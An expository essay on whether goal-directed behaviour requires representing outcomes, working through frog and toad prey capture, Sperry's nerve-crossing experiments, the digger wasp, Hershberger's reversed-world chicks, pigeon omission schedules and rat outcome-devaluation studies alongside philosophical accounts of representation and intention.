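# Does goal-directed behaviour require representing outcomes as desirable?

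## What separates an intention from a triggered routine?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour aimed at some result, such as getting food or reaching shelter. Biologists, psychologists, philosophers and people who build artificial intelligence all use the term, but they disagree about whether an animal or machine must have some idea of the result for the term to apply, and whether it must regard that result as worth having.

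When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, the frog shoots out its tongue and catches it. When a person notices that there is nothing for dinner, they walk to a shop. These cases are near opposite ends of the range from triggered routine to intention. Both the frog and the shopper get food, but the shopper set out because of an idea of having food and a preference for having it, and the frog may have had neither. The right kind of shadow on its retina may have triggered the strike, much as a tap below the kneecap triggers a kick. If so, what does the shopper have that the frog lacks, and can behaviour be aimed at anything without it?

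### The terms

An *outcome* is the state of affairs that a behaviour produces, such as having food in the mouth. A *routine* is an inborn or learned behaviour that a stimulus triggers and that does not depend on any representation of its outcome. A *habit* is a learned routine that past reward has strengthened and that occurs regardless of what its outcome is worth now. For example, a commuter who means to drive to the market on Saturday may take the road to the office out of habit. A *drive*, such as hunger or thirst, is a bodily state that makes a class of behaviours more likely. It can do this without representing food or water.

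A representation is, roughly, a state that stands for something else. It can describe how things are, as a map does, or specify how to make them, as a blueprint does. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2026) distinguishes brain states that work like blueprints from "triggers", which reliably bring about one specific behaviour. A motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract by firing, and Ward sees no point in adding that it represents a command to contract. On Ward's account, a state represents an outcome when it can bring that outcome about through different behaviours as circumstances change. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the grocery store, ask a neighbour, try the farmers' market or look in the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have. Only the outcome stays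 constant, so it is informative to describe the state as being about the outcome. A state that always happens to work through the same movements still qualifies if it would have produced different ones had those been blocked.

Ward acknowledges that her test has a weakness, because its result can depend on how finely we divide behaviour. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and anyone who counts those as two behaviours could conclude that something in the heart represents the circulation of the blood. Ward suggests that the right division depends either on the explanatory context or on the part of the system that uses the state, and grants that both replies have drawbacks. The same difficulty affects the frog, which strikes left at a fly on the left and right at a fly on the right, since this could count as one behaviour or many.

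A *goal representation* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides behaviour towards it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, emphasise that such a state combines with whatever else the agent knows, and they call this capacity to combine with new knowledge "perhaps the hallmark" of goal-directed behaviour. For example, a runner who has the goal of avoiding injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching helps. Goals differ from both desires and habits. A *desire* inclines an agent towards an outcome (theories differ a good deal on what more it involves), but a person can have one for years without acting on it, whereas a habit affects behaviour, though not always sensibly.

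*Intention* has a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, an intention is a state that represents an outcome and brings about action towards it. Anything with a working goal representation has such intentions, quite possibly including rats. In the narrow sense, an intention is a settled commitment to a plan. The main source for this sense is the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). Bratman argues that people are "planning creatures" who settle in advance what to do, sometimes choosing between equally attractive options, and that the decision then coordinates what they do later. A shopper who decides at breakfast to buy food after work does not normally reconsider at five o'clock, and makes smaller decisions to fit the plan, such as taking a bag and turning down a drink with colleagues. Bratman (1987) developed the account in a book that treats intentions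 as elements of partial plans.

Bratman distinguishes intentions from desires by the requirement that plans fit together. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

One of Bratman's thought experiments shows that someone can have an intention in the broad sense without having one in his sense. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying in each to steer a missile into a target. The player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but there is a reward for hitting either, and trying for both improves the odds. Suppose the player hits the first target. The player wanted to hit it, tried to, and succeeded through skill, so it seems right that the player hit it intentionally. Yet the player cannot have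 *intended* to hit it in Bratman's sense. The two targets are equivalent, so the player would also have to intend to hit the second, knowing that both intentions could not succeed. That would be irrational, but trying for both was a good strategy. In the broad sense, the player does have two intentions, because a representation of each target guides the corresponding hand.

Not everyone accepts that the narrow sense picks out a distinct state of mind. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the older view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. Donald Davidson's early theory was similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that to name the intention with which someone acts is only to redescribe the action in terms of a favourable attitude and a belief. This dispute matters a great deal for people but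 little for frogs, since nobody supposes that frogs make plans. The open question about frogs and rats concerns intention in the broad sense.

### Three claims behind one word

Calling behaviour goal-directed can mean three things. The weakest is that the behaviour reliably brings about some outcome, whatever goes on inside. Such behaviour is *outcome-directed*. A stronger meaning is that the agent represents the outcome and this representation guides the behaviour. The strongest is that the agent also represents the outcome as *desirable*, that is, as good or worth having for itself. A thermostat, a hungry rat and the shopper help to distinguish these meanings.

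A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open doors, which makes it outcome-directed on most accounts. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) recounts how Ernest Nagel and others in the mid-twentieth century tried to define a goal-directed system as one that reaches the same end from various starting points and by various paths, and compensates for disturbances. Even this modest notion is hard to define, because a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom. Okasha judges that no purely behavioural definition has managed to exclude the marble while also identifying which outcome is the goal and allowing for goals that a system never reaches.

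A thermostat is a borderline case of representing an outcome, but it does not represent one as desirable. Turning the dial up by one degree makes the room settle one degree warmer, so the setting has the fine-grained control over the outcome that Ward requires. But the device can affect the temperature only by switching the heating on or off. Ward refuses for the same reason to treat the Watt governor, a spinning regulator for steam engines, as representing what the engine should do, because its arms move the throttle valve through a single fixed linkage. A more lenient reader could point out that a thermostat compares a stand-in for the target with the actual temperature, and Okasha describes such a comparison as one way of producing goal-directed behaviour. If the thermostat could also close the windows and draw the curtains, it would do better on Ward's test, but there would still be no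 reason to think that warmth was good from its point of view.

When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, its pressing is outcome-directed, but observation alone does not show why it presses. It may be running a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press because pressing has produced food in the past. Or it may expect food and press because it wants food. The rat would behave the same way in either case as long as nothing changed. Okasha reports that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson therefore proposed making the food worthless to the rat, or making it depend on a different action, and seeing whether the pressing changes accordingly.

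All three claims hold for the shopper. If the shop is shut, the shopper tries the market. If a friend calls with a dinner invitation, the shopper drops the trip, because having groceries tonight no longer matters much. The first change of plan requires some representation of the outcome, and the second some representation of its value.

### Biological purposes and represented purposes

Ruth Millikan's *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* explains why the frog literally strikes *in order to* eat, even if its strike is a triggered routine. A behaviour's biological purpose is whatever useful effect it had often enough in the history of the species to help explain why the mechanism behind it exists today. A heartbeat serves to circulate blood, a blink to keep out sand, and a flick of the frog's tongue to get flies eaten. Researchers need such purposes even to describe what an animal is doing. Millikan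 imagines a mouse running across a kitchen floor away from a cat. The mouse is also running towards a broom and towards London, but only "away from the cat" describes how such running helped its ancestors.

An animal need not represent any of this. Blinking does not require a thought of sand, and learning alone does not supply one. Suppose someone smiles whenever Millikan blinks, and the smiles reinforce the blinking. Producing smiles then becomes a biological purpose of the blink, because evolution designed the learning system to work this way. Still, Millikan does not blink because of any thought of a smile, conscious or unconscious. Learned behaviour can therefore be a triggered routine, just as instinctive behaviour can.

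Millikan reserves the term "intentional purpose" for cases where an animal achieves its biological purposes by making and using inner representations of its surroundings or its goals. (In philosophy, "intentional" means being *about* something, not deliberate.) Her model is the dance of the honey bee. One bee dances at an angle that varies with the direction of the nectar, and other bees read the dance and fly there. Ward agrees that the dance represents a destination, since bees reach the same spot by flying differently in different winds. When a single animal contains the mechanism that makes such a representation, the representation itself and the mechanism that reads it, the result is a primitive kind of thought.

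The bee dance gives the location of the nectar and the instruction to go there in one inseparable signal, whereas people represent facts and goals separately. Someone who believes a shop is open won't go there unless they have a use for it, and someone who wants food can't act on that desire without some idea of where to find it. People form an intention only by combining beliefs and desires in reasoning. Millikan suspects that many animals never separate the two, and she places the frog's fly detector, if it represents anything at all, among the simplest cases. Her scheme therefore allows for creatures that do more than run routines but have nothing like human intentions.

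### How much of the dispute is verbal

In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes *outcome-directedness*, which depends only on behaviour, from *goal-directedness*, which requires real internal representations. The two often go by the same name. Some philosophers, following Daniel Dennett, would resist the contrast because they think representing a goal just is displaying the right pattern of behaviour. For realists about representation, two systems could behave alike even if only one of them had a goal.

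Okasha finds a similar mixture in biology, where scientists attribute goals in three different contexts. The debate that Nagel took part in concerned any process that reliably reaches an endpoint, including a tadpole's growth into a frog and the regulation of body temperature. Researchers on animal minds are interested in something more demanding, behaviour that stems from a mental representation of a goal. One of them has argued that a piping plover feigns a broken wing because it wants to lead an intruder away from its young. Evolutionary biologists say that worker honeybees eat the eggs of other workers because they "want" the queen's offspring raised instead. Okasha considers this a useful metaphor for what the behaviour evolved to do, but denies that the bee really wants anything.

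An insect that flies towards a light counts as goal-directed in the first of these debates but is a standard example of non-goal-directed behaviour in the second. Two biologists could therefore agree on every fact about the insect and still disagree about whether it is goal-directed. Biological purpose does not settle the matter either, because the outcome that a behaviour tracks can differ from the benefit that explains its evolution. Plankton move up and down in the water over the day in response to light, but Okasha thinks the benefit is probably something that correlates with light levels, such as safety from predators.

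Treating the frog and the shopper as the only two options also carries a risk. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to place agents in a space of many dimensions. They list representing the environment, having goals and assigning expected value to possible behaviours as separate capacities that each come in degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, while a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, has a little more.

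Even if we agreed on all these words, we would still not know what produces a given behaviour. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes the standard division, in which associations explain mere responses, while explaining purposive action requires citing the agent's reasons. This is a difference in causes, which we can investigate. It also affects what the behaviour can adjust to. Chai and Railton note that wired-in responses demand less cognition and work well in recurring circumstances, but are less flexible when circumstances change. A frog that runs a routine should keep striking when striking no longer gets it anything worth having, at least until it learns otherwise.

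An observer cannot tell from success or failure alone whether an agent represents a goal. The thermostat succeeds without representing one. A salmon that represents its home stream as a goal may still fail to reach it because the stream has dried up. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about artificial agents that navigate a grid. An agent with a mistaken picture of the grid can miss its target even though its actions would have worked if the picture had been right. Even solid evidence that an agent represents an outcome would not show that it has a plan, is conscious of anything, or regards the outcome as good.

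## Is a frog's strike at a fly a fixed routine?

Some parts of a frog's strike are fixed and others are adjustable. The strike takes a fraction of a second, but biologists have traced most of what happens in that time, from the image on the retina to the tongue hitting the fly. Frogs, including toads, suit this work because their vision is fairly simple. Their eyes do not follow prey, and the retina has no central patch of sharp vision that the animal must point at things.

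### From the retina to the tongue

For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve of leopard frogs. Earlier researchers had tested such fibres with small spots of light. Lettvin's group wanted to show the frog things it would eat or run from, so they put a metal hemisphere 14 inches across in front of its eye and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects around the inside. They found four kinds of fibre. One kind responds to edges that stay in view, another to moving edges and another to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called convexity detectors, is the reason the frog became well known among philosophers.

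A convexity detector fires when a small dark object moves into its patch of the visual field, and it keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark shape. A dark square slightly bigger than the patch produced a good response when it entered corner first, but none when it entered side first. The detector did not fire when Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog's eye. It fired well when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped responding when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these detectors "bug perceivers".

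The fibres respond the same way to a bug and to anything else of the same size and movement, and the frog itself can barely tell them apart. Lettvin and colleagues report that it will jump at a bit of dangled meat or any other small moving object, and that it will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

These recordings came from frogs that lay motionless on a cork platform, so they show what information leaves the eye and not how the brain uses it. Starting in the 1960s, the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert and his group studied the next stage in common toads. They put a toad in a small glass cylinder, moved a strip of cardboard around it and measured how often the toad turned to follow, which is the first step of an attack. When the strip moved lengthwise, as a worm does, the toads turned towards it readily, and up to a point they turned more often for longer strips. When the same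 strip stood upright and moved sideways, they almost never turned. Valdez and Nishikawa, in *Sensory modulation and behavioral choice during feeding in the Australian frog*, describe the toads as perceiving the crosswise strip as a threat. The toads respond to how the strip lies relative to its direction of travel, so a millipede is prey to a toad whether it walks along the ground or climbs a blade of grass.

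Ewert's group also recorded from the optic tectum, the main visual area of the amphibian midbrain, while toads moved about freely. Some neurons there responded more to strips moving lengthwise than to strips moving crosswise, and in a hungry toad their firing rose just before the animal turned or snapped. Still, many cells may distinguish the shapes together, rather than one such cell acting as the trigger. Salamanders also prefer shapes that move along their own length, but the review *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist’s brain* reports that individual neurons in the salamander tectum generally do not show this preference.

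An attack normally has four steps: the toad turns towards the prey, walks up to it, fixes it with both eyes and snaps. Each step changes where the prey appears in the toad's visual field, and the new position triggers the next step. The steps therefore come in a sensible order even if nothing in the toad represents the meal. If the prey vanishes at the last moment, the toad may snap at the empty spot, so its brain evidently retains information about prey for a short while. This information is about where the prey was and need not include what snapping will achieve.

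The final movement varies a good deal between species. Nishikawa explains in *Neuromuscular control of prey capture in frogs* that a toad's opening jaws help to fling its tongue out at more than 30 times the acceleration of gravity, and the toad cannot correct it on the way. Toads and other frogs with this kind of tongue hit their target only about a third of the time. Some tree frogs have short tongues they can adjust during the strike, and succeed about 95% of the time. *Hemisus*, an African frog with a slow tongue that it can steer in three dimensions, almost never misses.

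How a movement unfolds once it has started is weak evidence of whether the animal started it for the sake of an outcome. A toad's strike could be goal-directed even though the toad cannot correct its tongue partway through, just as a darts player throws intentionally but cannot correct the dart in flight. The frog *Hemisus* can steer its tongue, but steering only requires some comparison of the tongue's position with the target's, so it doesn't prove that the frog has a goal.

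### Frogs that never learned to aim

A better test is to make the strike fail and see what the animal does. The psychobiologist Roger Sperry did this by surgery, relying on amphibians' ability to regrow a cut optic nerve. In an experiment he described in 1957, he cut a frog's optic nerves where they cross and rejoined them so that each eye grew connections to the wrong side of the brain. When a fly moved on the frog's left, the frog struck at the corresponding point on its right. In other experiments he rotated the eye in its socket, and the animals' aim shifted to match. After a half turn, they looked for things in exactly the opposite direction.

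Sperry reported that the frogs with crossed nerves went on like this "indefinitely", with no sign that experience corrected them, and that the errors of animals with rotated eyes persisted in the same way. He gave no figure in weeks or months. Voneida's 1997 memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, *Roger Wolcott Sperry*, adds that no amount of training changed the reversed responses.

An independent replication supports him. *Functional Polarization in Retinal Development and Its Reestablishment in Regenerating Retinae* reports Stone's study of vision in 100 grafted eyes of adult newts. Stone also rotated eyes in place, leaving the optic nerve intact. When he brought a lure near a newt with a rotated eye, the newt searched on the opposite side. When he turned the eye back, the newt behaved normally again. This suggests that it had not learned to compensate for the rotation, because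 if it had, it should have started making errors at that point.

Pallas (2017) dissents in *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, writing that frogs can eventually correct the wiring between eye and brain and so regain their aim, and that Sperry did not realise this. She gives no reference for this claim. The evidence she does cite concerns tadpoles of the clawed frog *Xenopus*, which can realign the connections that combine input from the two eyes after an eye is rotated. This wiring is flexible, but bringing two eyes into agreement is different from learning to hit a fly. Pallas suggests that such changes follow the rule that neurons which fire together strengthen their connections. A brain could apply that rule without registering whether the animal had caught anything.

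The frog's failure to correct its strikes may be weaker evidence of a fixed routine than it seems. The frog might want the fly and strike to the right because surgery has caused it to represent the fly as being there. It would then be acting sensibly on a false representation.

Sperry's frogs kept missing, even though correcting their aim would not have required a goal. If success strengthened a direction of strike and failure weakened it, a frog would gradually have found the right direction by habit, without any idea of food. So ordinary reward learning cannot change the aim of the strike, which is a more basic deficiency than the lack of a goal. One might object that a frog that wanted flies would notice that it never got any, but the misses leave open whether the frog has a goal that its aiming system cannot serve.

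A later experiment makes it less plausible that the frog acts on a single false picture of its surroundings. *Two Visual Systems in the Frog* (1973) describes how the neuroscientist David Ingle removed the tectum on one side of the brain, after which the cut nerve fibres grew into the tectum on the other side. The frogs then reacted to prey and threats as if each were at its mirror-image position, but they located stationary barriers correctly. If they had been acting on one picture, they should have been wrong about the barriers too. The strike appears to depend on its own visual pathway, and correct information elsewhere in the brain does not reach it.

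This does not show that everything a frog does is fixed, and frogs are not the only animals built this way. Sperry crossed the nerves of the hind feet in young rats, so that a shock to the right foot made the rat pull back its left. Prolonged retraining did not correct the response. Few people would conclude that rats have no goals. The experiments show that in both animals growth lays down some circuits that experience cannot revise, but an animal can have much more flexible circuits as well.

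### Hunger, stings and the choice between tongue and jaws

Other evidence suggests the strike is not a simple reflex like the knee jerk, because the same moving insect can trigger it on one day and not on another. A well-fed toad does not attack. Common toads do not eat at all during the mating season, when the neurons that normally respond to prey respond weakly or not at all.

But hunger can have this effect without any representation of food, by changing the threshold for striking. A movement that would not have triggered a strike before now does. This makes the strike a routine modulated by hunger. To show more than that, an experimenter would have to make one particular food less valuable to the toad and find that it promptly stopped attacking that food, which is the idea behind outcome devaluation.

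Stinging insects seem to provide stronger evidence, because toads learn from encounters with them. The zoologist Hugh Cott reported in 1936 that common toads learned to refuse hive bees after some experience with them. In 1960 Lincoln Brower and colleagues found that toads which had learned to refuse bumblebees also refused a robber fly that resembles them. So a toad does not strike at everything of the right size and movement, because its past experience can lead it to refuse some insects.

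A toad that refuses a bee may foresee the sting, but there is a simpler explanation. When the toad struck at a striped, buzzing insect and got hurt, the pain weakened the link between that sight and striking, so the sight no longer triggers a strike. This would also explain why the toad mistakenly refuses the robber fly, which looks like a bee but doesn't sting, although a toad that expected a sting would make the same mistake. We could distinguish the two explanations if a toad learned that bees were bad without ever being hurt by striking at one, and then refused a bee.

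The bee experiments and Sperry's results together show that learning affects one part of the strike but not another. A toad can learn whether to strike at a kind of insect, but frogs did not learn to correct their aim when it was off. The comparison is imperfect because the species differ. The strike as a whole is therefore not fixed, though it may still be a routine, since a routine can be learned or unlearned.

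Valdez and Nishikawa filmed five young Australian frogs of the species *Cyclorana novaehollandiae* catching termites, crickets, waxworms, earthworms and newborn mice, and analysed 126 captures in detail. The frogs picked up termites, crickets and waxworms with the tongue. They seized earthworms and mice with the jaws, tipping the head down for worms and up for mice. A statistical procedure correctly identified the prey from these movements in 119 of the 126 captures. Valdez and Nishikawa concluded that the frogs chose mainly by looking at the prey. They hypothesised that the frog first picks tongue or jaws according to the prey's size. The prey's length and height would then determine which way the head tips in a jaw capture, and its speed would determine the details of a tongue capture.

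The frogs get food into the mouth in several ways and match the method to the prey, so they seem to pass Ward's test for representing an outcome, and their feeding is hard to call a single reflex.

The proposed sequence of choices, however, works equally well with no state that stands for food in the mouth. It sorts prey by size, shape and speed and connects each type to a movement. The frog's feeding would then be a small collection of routines, with a sorting mechanism that selects among them. Ward's test requires that the animal would switch to another method if the usual one were blocked, and the sorting mechanism does not provide this. If a frog with a numbed tongue immediately used its jaws on a cricket, this would suggest that it was trying to get the cricket and not just running the cricket routine. Valdez and Nishikawa studied the senses that guide feeding and analysed only strikes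 in which the frog caught its prey, so their results cannot show what a frog does when its first method fails.

Frogs and toads will take a different path to prey when a barrier is in the way, but they may not need to represent the destination to do so. If prey attracts the animal and barriers repel it, the two influences could combine to produce a detour. Ingle's finding that separate visual systems handle prey and barriers makes this a natural explanation but does not prove it.

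### Neither a description nor a command

Even if nothing in the frog represents the *outcome* of the strike, the signal from its eye might still represent something, and that content might include a goal. Millikan considers translating the signal into English as a description, "There's a fly here now", or as a command, "Quick, snap here now". She argues that both translations are wrong.

Her reason is that a description has to contrast with other things the same system could have represented. A person who thinks there is a fly here could have thought that there was no fly here, or that there was a cat here, or a fish here on Tuesday at four. When the frog's detector fires, the time and place of the firing correspond to the time and place of a fly, and only these can vary. The detector can't represent the absence of a fly, or a fly that was there yesterday.

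Much the same is true of the command, though Millikan makes this point about human desires, not frogs. A human desire must combine with a belief to produce action, but the frog's signal needs no separate belief. As in the bee dance, describing and commanding have not yet separated, so it is misleading to call one half of the signal the frog's belief or the other half its goal.

Ewert's recordings complicate this slightly, because some neurons in the tectum of a well-fed toad still respond differently to prey and non-prey even though the toad does not attack. This signal would begin to function as a description of prey, separate from a command to attack, if the toad also used it for something else, such as remembering where insects gather and returning when hungry. The recordings do not show any such use. They show a signal that fails to reach the threshold for action, which is not enough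 to make it a description.

Philosophers have also argued about whether the frog's signal means *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. The dispute is mostly about what counts as an error. If the signal means *food*, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, but if it means *small dark moving thing*, the frog was right about the pellet and merely unlucky. The choice matters less for the question of goals, because recognising food does not require wanting it, as when a person with no appetite recognises a sandwich. Although the frog needs food, a signal that means "food here" only describes the frog's surroundings. It does not represent the frog as having eaten, let alone represent eating as good.

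### The wasp that is less rigid than its reputation

A digger wasp, *Sphex*, plays the same role in these arguments as the frog. The female paralyses a cricket to feed her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. The check looks like a sensible precaution, but if someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the popular version, which Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made famous, she does this every time the cricket is moved, and the repetition is taken to show that she never had a purpose.

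The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the repetition in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket some forty times, and she inspected the burrow every time. But when he tried the experiment on wasps from another colony, they took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back through its sources and found that later studies also had mixed results. Some wasps keep repeating the inspection, but this is not the standard outcome, and the retellings left out the wasps that stopped.

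This correction does not show that the wasp has a goal. Animals often respond less to a repeated stimulus, so a wasp that skips the inspection on the third round may simply have become used to finding the burrow in order. But writers who wanted an example of pure rigidity used only half of Fabre's observations, and accounts of the frog may be similarly selective.

A frog's strike at a fly is a fixed routine to some extent. The claim that a frog will starve among motionless food is probably the most repeated sentence in the literature on frog vision. Lettvin and colleagues wrote it in an opening description of how frogs behave, and it was not a result of their experiment. Later work on toads qualifies it. When a toad moves its head, the image of a stationary object sweeps across its retina, and the toad may attack the object if the background is plain. On a textured background, such as a forest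 floor, it ignores the object. The rule that "only moving things are food" is therefore a rule about moving images, and it has exceptions that depend on what the animal itself is doing. These findings don't imply that the toad represents a meal, but they are better evidence than the anecdote for anyone who uses the frog as the standard example of a routine.

### How far the example reaches

The frog is good evidence that outcome-directed behaviour does not *require* a goal representation. A frog could stay fed with a small-object detector, a threshold that hunger adjusts, a way of learning not to strike at targets that hurt, and a few movements matched to types of prey. None of these has to represent being fed. We therefore can't infer a goal just because a behaviour is useful and well timed.

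The known facts can be explained without such a representation, which is a reason not to posit one but does not prove that frogs lack it. The experiments described here changed the frog's aim, its appetite and its experience of particular insects. None of them lowered the value of a familiar food separately from the strike and then tested whether the frog struck less before it had a chance to relearn. Even a clear negative result would apply only to feeding. Common toads also travel up to five kilometres to breed in the pond where they grew up, and researchers do not fully understand how they find their way at night. The mechanism that guides this journey may differ from the one that fires the tongue.

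## How can an experiment show that an animal acts for an outcome?

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding whether an animal acts on an intention. The action must depend on a belief that it causes some outcome and on a current desire for that outcome. Heyes and Dickinson restate and defend the proposal in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They also require the belief and the desire to interact rationally. The lever-pressing rat meets the standard only if it presses because it wants food and believes that pressing produces it.

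Here, saying that a rat has a "belief" means only that it represents the causal relation between an action and its outcome. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of course notes, matches terms from different fields. What philosophers call a desire, researchers on animal learning call a representation of the outcome's current value, and decision theorists call a preference. The belief criterion is stricter than Ward's test for representing an outcome, because a state can pass Ward's test even if the animal does not represent which behaviour leads to which outcome.

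Each criterion matches one of the two tests Dickinson proposed for the rat. Changing what the action produces tests for the belief, and making the food worthless tests for the desire.

### Why useful behaviour proves little

Ants carry dead nest-mates out of the nest, which keeps the nest clean. But *What Behaviour is About* (Chappell, 2005) explains that they are responding to oleic acid, a chemical that forms as corpses decay. If someone daubs the acid on a bit of paper, the ants remove the paper. They will also drag out a live nest-mate that smells of the acid, however much it struggles. Someone watching an undisturbed nest would never discover this, because there the things that smell of oleic acid are corpses.

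Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution fits behaviour to the conditions an animal normally meets, so even a mere routine will look rational in those conditions. Intention, however, depends on whether the individual animal's psychological processes are rational. An experimenter therefore has to create a situation in which the usual relation between action and outcome no longer holds.

Learning creates the same problem within one lifetime. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, describes how Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" in the 1890s, with food in view outside. A cat clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until it happened to work the device that opened the door. Over repeated trials, it escaped faster. Thorndike concluded that escape had strengthened a connection between the sight of the box and a certain movement, so the cat made that movement whenever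 it was in the box, without understanding how the device worked. On this view, which he called the law of effect, the outcome strengthens the connection but is not itself part of what the cat learns. A cat that works this way has a habit, but it behaves just like a cat that wants to get out and knows how.

### Chicks that chased their food away

The ideal test for the belief criterion reverses the usual effect of an action. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) set up such a test for 40 cockerel chicks that were a few days old. Photocells tracked each chick as it walked along a narrow alley, and a motor moved a food cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach the food only by walking away from it. If one of these chicks backed away by 5 centimetres, for example, the cup followed by 10 and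 the gap shrank by 5.

For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could still reach it by approaching but had to walk twice as far. Hershberger also had the walls move with the cup in some groups but not in others.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the food. The control chicks succeeded on 99% of trials when only the cup moved and on 94% when the walls moved too. The chicks in the reversed world succeeded on 35% and 22%, respectively. Many of them ran after the cup so persistently that they pushed it to the end of the alley. When Hershberger turned off the machinery on the last day, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks must have been hungry and able to walk to a cup.

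This resembles what happened to Sperry's frogs, except that Hershberger altered the surroundings rather than the animal. Unlike the frogs, some chicks made progress. When only the cup moved, all but one of the chicks at some point succeeded four times in a row from the farthest starting position, about half a metre from the cup. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the place where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to the tape. With more practice they got worse, because they began turning towards the cup too early, and once they had turned they chased it away.

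One chick in the group with moving walls found a better method. It held its head high and sidestepped along the alley until the tape above the cup was directly in front of it, and only then lowered its head to eat. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it stopped in the wrong place and looked down at the cup, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

Heyes and Dickinson count the chicks' persistence as evidence against an intention. If a chick approached food because it believed that approaching would get it there, it should have given up that belief after dozens of failures. Hershberger thought the chick does have an intention, which is to see the cup grow larger, and that its legs automatically move to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. In the reversed world, this movement increases the difference, which prompts more of the same movement,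 much as a thermostat wired backwards would turn on the heating in a warm room.

These two readings are compatible. The chick may have an internal target, as a thermostat arguably does, without representing how its own movements affect its distance from the cup. It would then fail the belief criterion even if an internal state of the chick represented being at the food.

### Pigeons that undo their own success

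In an *omission schedule*, food arrives only if the animal does not make a particular response. Pigeons are good subjects for this because they peck at a small light that regularly comes on before food, even when they would get the food without pecking. Heyes and Dickinson show what one pigeon did when pecking the light began to cancel the food.

At first the pigeon pecked on every trial, which cancelled the food. After enough trials without food, the light no longer signalled food, so the bird lost interest and stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, so the light became attractive and the bird went back to pecking, which cancelled the food again. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

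When the bird got food on trials without pecking, it started pecking again. If it had been keeping track of what its pecks did, that food would have given it a reason to keep holding back. The bird was evidently responding to whether the light predicted food rather than to what pecking achieved.

Psychologists call this kind of learning Pavlovian, after Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at signals of food although salivating did nothing to produce the food. Blaisdell cites a 1979 experiment by Peter Holland in which rats learned to approach a food dispenser during a tone, although doing so cancelled the food. The response can appear even if it has never brought the animal food. Chicks that had been force-fed all their lives, and so had never pecked at food, still pecked at a lit key that signalled food.

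The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might keep a false belief because it sometimes gets what it wants. Hershberger's chicks reached the food on about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this cannot explain the pigeon's cycle, because the bird got food only when it did not peck, and getting food made it peck again.

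That answer is convincing for the pigeon. It is less convincing for the chicks, because some of them occasionally got food by chasing the cup. Hershberger saw them snatch a beakful from it as it retreated.

These experiments also do not show that pigeons or chicks lack goals, because they test approaching and pecking at food or its signals, the responses most likely to be Pavlovian. Lever pressing in rats provides better evidence of acting for an outcome. In 1971 Davis and Bitterman compared rats whose presses postponed food with rats that received food at the same times whatever they did. The rats whose presses postponed food stopped pressing sooner. Their behaviour was therefore sensitive to what pressing caused, although reward learning without any belief could also have produced this result.

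### Making the food worthless

The test for desire is *outcome devaluation*. Edward Tolman's laboratory tried something similar decades before Dickinson. According to Blaisdell, rats ran through a maze nine times to get bran mash, and on the tenth run found sunflower seeds, which they like less. They were slower on the eleventh run. This suggests that they had expected bran mash, but the disappointing tenth run may instead have directly weakened the habit of running.

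Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, designed an experiment that avoids this problem. It had three steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type of food that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave some rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for. They gave the control rats an aversion to the other food. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain, the method was to inject lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, after they had eaten.
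3. The rats returned to the lever, but pressing no longer produced any food.

In the last step, the control rats pressed the lever more than the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for. Both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike a food, so illness in general cannot explain the difference. A later test, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever could not have become a signal of illness either, since the rats were made ill away from it.

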